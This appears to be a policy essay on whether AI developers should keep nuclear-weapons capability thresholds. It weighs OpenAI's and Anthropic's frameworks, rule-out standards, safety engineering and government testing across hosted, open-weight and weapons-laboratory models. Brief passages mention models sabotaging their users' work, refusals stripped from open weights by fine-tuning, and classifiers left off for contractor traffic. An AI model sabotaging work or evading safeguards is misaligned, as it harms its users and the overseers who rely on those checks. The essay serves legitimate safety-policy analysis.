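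OpenAI doesn't say which of these conditions nuclear weapons fail to meet, though it can hardly be severity. It explains that basic design information is public, but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, and the material and equipment are hard to get. It concludes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context", which is mostly a measurement problem. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about building weapons, and tests whether they do. If it came to see the nuclear danger as greater, it would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

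This arrangement may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI's later card for Astra still covers only the three tracked categories.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* does include nuclear information. So does the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to assess their most capable models for four kinds of risk, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk.

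OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU code and a California law, suggests that this duty may have little effect in the nuclear case. The framework has three tiers of CBRN ability. The lowest covers models that are hardly more useful than a search engine, and OpenAI wrote the two higher ones around chemical and biological threats. The company repeats that it can't fully study nuclear weapons without classified information, and promises more research. A model could therefore become much more helpful to a nuclear weapons programme without clearly reaching a higher tier.

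### Shown, or not ruled out

A developer can add safeguards when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, or earlier, when it can no longer rule the ability out. Anthropic added them at the earlier point when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) then in force, it had promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

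Opus 4 did better than earlier models on Anthropic's evaluations, and Anthropic decided that it "could no longer confidently rule out" useful help to people with a basic scientific or technical background. It had not established that the model could help someone make a weapon, and it called the decision precautionary. The new safeguards were narrowly aimed at certain tasks in developing any of the four kinds of CBRN weapon, although Anthropic had concentrated its evaluations on biology. While one threshold covered all four, worrying results in biology could also trigger protection against nuclear misuse, which they would no longer do under the present thresholds.

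Other companies have reasoned the same way. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites a 2026 industry safety report which found that several leading companies had recently added restrictions because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices with chemical or biological weapons.

This kind of caution can soon prove justified. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7, 2026, that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its highest threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, from results that came in over the previous few days. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company now believed the model met the threshold.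 A developer that waited for the ability to be shown would have responded 25 days later.

The two standards lead to different decisions whenever the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose one developer adds safeguards only when it is at least 90% sure that a model has an ability, and a more cautious one adds them unless the chance is below 1%. If there is a 10% chance that a model can work out some nuclear secret, a negative result from a comprehensive test with a sensitivity of 0.9 lowers that chance to 1.1%. The cautious developer would still add safeguards and the other would not. If different testers then ran an independent test with the same sensitivity and also found nothing, the chance would fall to about 0.1%, and neither developer would add safeguards.

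A developer might also get below 1% without testing, if it could show that the secret was missing from the training data and that no amount of reasoning would recover it. Anthropic made room for such arguments in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Khlaaf's point about missing data could be part of that case but wouldn't be enough by itself.

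OpenAI seems to treat uncertainty differently in different fields. It took its uncertainty about Astra's cyber abilities as a reason to act as if the model had crossed the threshold, yet it has no threshold for nuclear weapons, partly because nuclear abilities are hard to assess. A reasonable defence is that Anthropic and OpenAI had evidence from their models' rising scores, whereas a developer that acted on ignorance alone would need safeguards against everything that nobody had tested. However, a company that doesn't test its models' nuclear knowledge will never see those scores rise.

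Ruling out a dangerous capability also gets harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it liked. It committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, rather than relying on those judgments alone. If the same happens with nuclear knowledge, a rule-out standard will eventually require safeguards on every leading model, and test results will have little influence on whether safeguards are applied.

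### The case against a threshold

Khlaaf's objections suggest an argument for leaving nuclear weapons out of the thresholds altogether, at least for a model that never saw the secrets:

1. The developer trained the model on no secret nuclear data.
2. Nobody has demonstrated a way for a model to gain the ability without such data.
3. The ability would not give anyone a weapon, because they would still lack the nuclear material.
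4. Applying a threshold anyway does harm. Passing the test gives false reassurance, and the effort draws attention away from dangers that already exist.

A single leaked document in the training data could invalidate the claim that the model saw no secrets. Only someone with a security clearance could reliably search for it. Testers could also detect the leak indirectly, if the model reliably recalled a secret fact that nobody could derive from public science.

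If a model derived one important secret from public sources, and someone who knew the answer confirmed it, that would disprove the claim that no route to the ability exists. Nobody has published such a case. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make the claim weaker than it was when Khlaaf spoke to WIRED, but they are only indirect evidence about weapons.

The lack of a published case is also weak evidence. Hardly anyone outside the government could recognise a correct derivation, and the NNSA doesn't publish what it finds, so the public record would look much the same whether or not the agency had seen one.

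The argument from nuclear material doesn't apply to a government that already has the material but lacks designers. A programme that had enough material for a weapon but was held up for years by the design would be good evidence against the argument, as would a model that gave substantial help with producing the material. Even where the argument succeeds, it concerns the harm a model could do rather than the model's ability. It is a reason to spend less on nuclear testing than on biological testing, but doesn't show that a nuclear test would be meaningless.

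There is now some evidence that thresholds can give false reassurance, though it comes from biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. The company introduced its blocking classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic through the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers covered by Anthropic's lower weapons threshold.

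Anyone who read in 2025 that Anthropic had added the safeguards would reasonably have assumed they were on. But the failure was in the safeguards, not in the decision to require them, and outsiders learned about it because Anthropic reported it. Without a threshold, the company might have had no such safeguards.

The claim about diverted attention is harder to test because the relevant evidence isn't public, including how much companies spend on each danger. The claim would look weak if nuclear work were a small part of that spending, or if the same staff and tools also protected people against more ordinary misuse. It would look stronger if a company had cancelled work on a present harm to pay for nuclear testing.

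### Who should choose the threshold?

Khlaaf's criticism of thresholds goes beyond nuclear secrets. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to how AI companies choose their thresholds and to the kind of test they use.

One approach to setting thresholds starts from the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later worked on civilian nuclear power and helped to found modern risk analysis. In this tradition, risk tolerance is how much risk a society or a person is willing to bear, and a risk threshold is the level above which someone has to act. The threshold should follow from the tolerance. Starr thought that engineers in a democracy should estimate the risks and let others decide which are acceptable. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk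 that people accept in everyday life.

The AI companies' thresholds don't specify how likely a harm can be before the company has to act. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, specifies only the size of the harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a lower figure, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, which matches the definition in California's law on frontier AI. An elected legislature has therefore had some say in what counts as a catastrophe, but not in what chance of one is tolerable.

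The choice can't be avoided, because the cautious developer's 1% in the example above assumes that releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one to add safeguards. Someone who thought it was 1,000 times as bad would want the chance to be about 0.1%. More testing can't show which ratio is right, and Khlaaf and Myers West make a strong case that the companies shouldn't choose it alone.

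Anthropic, for example, did not need any regulator or legislature to agree when it removed its nuclear threshold, though the removal may well have been sensible. Under the company's rules, the chief executive and another senior official propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that the company set up.

Khlaaf and Myers West also deny that a capability test can replace safety engineering. In older engineering disciplines, engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. An aviation authority, for example, certifies an aircraft design against requirements for that design rather than applying a general test of vehicle safety. General capability tests aren't tied to a particular use, so on this view they can't show that any use is safe. Khlaaf and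 Myers West also criticise Google DeepMind's framework for treating a safety case as a way to set targets, when engineers use one to show that a system meets a target already set.

One example of a proper target is the way engineers grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed. The lowest grade allows a failure rate between 1% and 10%, and the highest requires one between 0.001% and 0.01%. Anthropic's nuclear classifier missed 5.2% of harmful prompts. That would put it in the lowest grade, but only if real users disguised their questions no better than the company's invented users did.

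The contractor failure supports this part of their argument well. Anthropic could have run its capability tests perfectly and still missed that thousands of people were using its models with the classifiers off. An engineer writing a safety case would normally list every way of reaching the model and check that the safeguard covers each one.

But safety engineering is less helpful for finding out whether a model has weapons knowledge. Starr's method requires an estimate of how often something goes wrong. Reactor engineers can estimate this from records of failed pumps and valves, but nobody has a record of chatbots helping to make nuclear weapons. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves classify misuse by outsiders as a different kind of problem from the hazards that safety engineers study. They also concede that careful safety thinking can make capability tests more useful. A developer that wants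 to know whether its model could help a stranger design a weapon will still have to test the model, and could then use a safety case to identify what else it needs to know.

### The case for a threshold

The argument for keeping a nuclear threshold relies less on what a model knows at the time of the test:

1. Public material may be enough for a workable design.
2. People give models new tools and documents after the test.
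3. Models keep getting better at reasoning.
4. Safeguards take time to build, so work on them has to begin before anyone shows that a model has the ability.

The Livermore physicists' experiment is the best evidence that public material may be enough. The most direct way to test that claim for AI would be to repeat the experiment with a leading model. The government could give the model the public literature, a computer and several weeks, and have weapons designers judge the results. A group of young physicists with the same resources would be the control. If the physicists made real progress and the model made none, a developer would have good reason to think the public literature was not enough for that model.

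OpenAI acknowledges in its rules that a model can become more dangerous after testing. If the existing reports no longer apply, the company requires a new assessment when it publishes a model's weights, lets users fine-tune the model or adds significant features. Testers could show that new tools make no difference by giving the model those tools during the test.

A model could not recover a secret that is an isolated fact by using tools or reasoning better. If someone with clearance reviewed the important secrets and found that nearly all were isolated facts, progress in tools or reasoning would matter much less. The government could do this review without testing any model, and could perhaps publish the rough proportions without revealing a secret.

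The history of Anthropic's classifier gives some support to the claim that safeguards take time. About 16 months passed between the NNSA's first tests of Claude and Anthropic's announcement that the classifier was running. OpenAI confirmed Astra's cyber abilities less than a month after it began to suspect them. If a nuclear ability appeared as quickly, a company with no safeguard in development would have one more than a year too late.

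However, a company wouldn't start from nothing now. OpenAI points out that it can reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, and Anthropic already has a list of nuclear risk indicators. A developer could refute this premise by showing that it can adapt an existing classifier to a new danger within a few days and that the adapted classifier works. Safeguards also have drawbacks. According to Constantin's report, OpenAI's new monitoring, introduced for other dangers, requires about 20% more computing. A nuclear classifier may need much less, but its false alarms would mostly affect students, engineers and people following the news.

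These four premises justify repeated testing and modest safeguards better than they justify withholding a model, because all four could be true of a model that can't yet help anyone build a weapon. The case against a threshold can understate the risk, because a model that knows none of the secrets when tested could later become useful to a weapons programme without being trained on any of them.

### A hosted chatbot

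The case against a threshold is strongest for a chatbot like Claude, which runs on its developer's computers and, as far as anyone knows, has learned no secrets. The developer can monitor its use, change its safeguards and withdraw it if necessary. The developer could therefore partly reverse the effects of a mistaken negative result, although nobody could take back answers the model had already given.

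If safeguards are required only after someone shows that a model has the dangerous ability, a model that never saw the data needs none beyond ordinary refusals. If the developer must instead rule the ability out, the decision depends on how likely the model is to derive something important from public science. Someone who puts that chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 10% will disagree about safeguards even when they accept the same test results.

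A threshold seems worth keeping here if the developer uses it to decide when to test again and when to strengthen a classifier that is already running. A long delay in releasing the chatbot would be hard to justify on present evidence. Khlaaf's warning applies most clearly to the developer's announcement of the result. "We found no nuclear weapons knowledge" would mislead many readers because it leaves out that the developer expected to find none.

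### An open-weight model trained on filtered data

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them, and users can remove the model's refusals. A classifier on the developer's computers can't screen how people use copies they run themselves. The argument about building safeguards in time is much stronger for these models, because the developer can only add safeguards before the release.

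If a developer filters public documents about nuclear physics and engineering out of the training data and then releases the model's weights, anyone with those documents can restore much of what the model lost by fine-tuning it on them, probably at little cost. OpenAI accordingly says that its tests should include fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights. A negative result on the filtered model alone would be a poor reason to release it. The developer should at least have people with clearance test a private copy trained on the public documents.

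If the missing material is secret, users can't easily restore it, so the model is in much the same position as the hosted chatbot. The exception is a government with its own weapons programme. It could privately train the published model on its classified files, then use the model to work on problems the government hadn't solved. Tests of the model as released wouldn't measure how useful it would be after that training, though the government would already need to have made a good deal of progress.

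The two standards differ most in this case. A developer that has to hold back only a model proven to have the ability can publish the weights after a test that doesn't find it. If the developer has to rule the ability out, it must also consider everything users might add in later years, including better methods for eliciting what the model can do. Ruling the ability out may never be possible, and the requirement would then amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models. Whether that is too cautious depends on the public's tolerance for risk, as Khlaaf and Myers West argue.

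### A model at a weapons laboratory

A model that never saw the data can soon gain access to it at a weapons laboratory such as Los Alamos, which already runs OpenAI's models on a classified network. The NNSA has said little publicly about which files the models can open, but The Decoder reported in March 2026 that models in classified settings could read secret documents.

A model that can read the files doesn't need to derive what they contain, so the earlier negative result from a test without them would no longer indicate what it could do.

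The companies' thresholds don't fit this case well either. They mostly depend on whether a model could help a novice or replace a scarce expert. The users at Los Alamos are experts with clearances, and the model was installed to help them, so finding that it can help with weapons work would not be a reason to remove it.

The relevant dangers are instead that the model might show a document to someone who isn't cleared for it, or give a confident wrong answer that an engineer relies on. An insider might also steal the secrets or the weights, as Klaus Fuchs passed on the design of the first American bomb. When Anthropic revised its security standard in May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to meet. Its 2026 policy recommends protection even against malicious employees with the most access, but only for models far more capable than the weapons thresholds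 require. Anthropic also expects that the danger of a model sabotaging its users' work may come to apply to systems inside governments.

Khlaaf and Myers West are most persuasive about these dangers, because safety engineers know how to study dangers of this kind. The use is specific, the users are known, and the laboratory can state what failure rate it will tolerate. They argue that commercial models bring new weaknesses into military systems, partly because armed forces and the public use versions of the same models and someone could tamper with the shared data or weights. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

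| | Hosted chatbot | Open-weight model | Model at a weapons laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have secret data? | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if it can read the files |
| Can the developer add safeguards later? | Yes | No | Yes, with the laboratory |
| Decision if someone must show the ability | Release with ordinary refusals | Publish after a clean test | Treat the threshold as crossed |
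| Decision if the developer must rule it out | Depends on the chance of deriving secrets | Hold back until tests cover what users could add | Treat the threshold as crossed |
| Most useful evidence | Repeated tests with tools and time | Tests of a copy trained on public material | A safety case for the particular use |

### Who does the nuclear testing?

All of this depends on someone with clearance running the tests. American developers have tested for biological and chemical dangers themselves, with outside help, and left nuclear testing to the government. Under OpenAI's framework, nuclear questions go to "US national security stakeholders", and Anthropic relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration.

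President Trump's 2026 order gives the government up to a month to vet a model before release, but only if the developer agrees. The developer remains responsible for the safeguards in its products. The ATOMIC Act would go further than the order, but Congress has not passed it.

A month is long enough to question a model thoroughly and let it work on hard problems for days at a time. It is probably too short to build a positive control that contains real secrets, so the agency would need to prepare one in advance from an older model. The agency could then use the same control for every developer, which would make the results easier to compare.

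The larger weakness is that companies and the government can each leave the matter to the other. If a company has no nuclear threshold, no test result would oblige it to act, and the government doesn't have to test a model that nobody submits. European regulators can ask a company that has signed the EU code how it assesses nuclear risk, but they presumably can't see the American secrets needed to check the answer.
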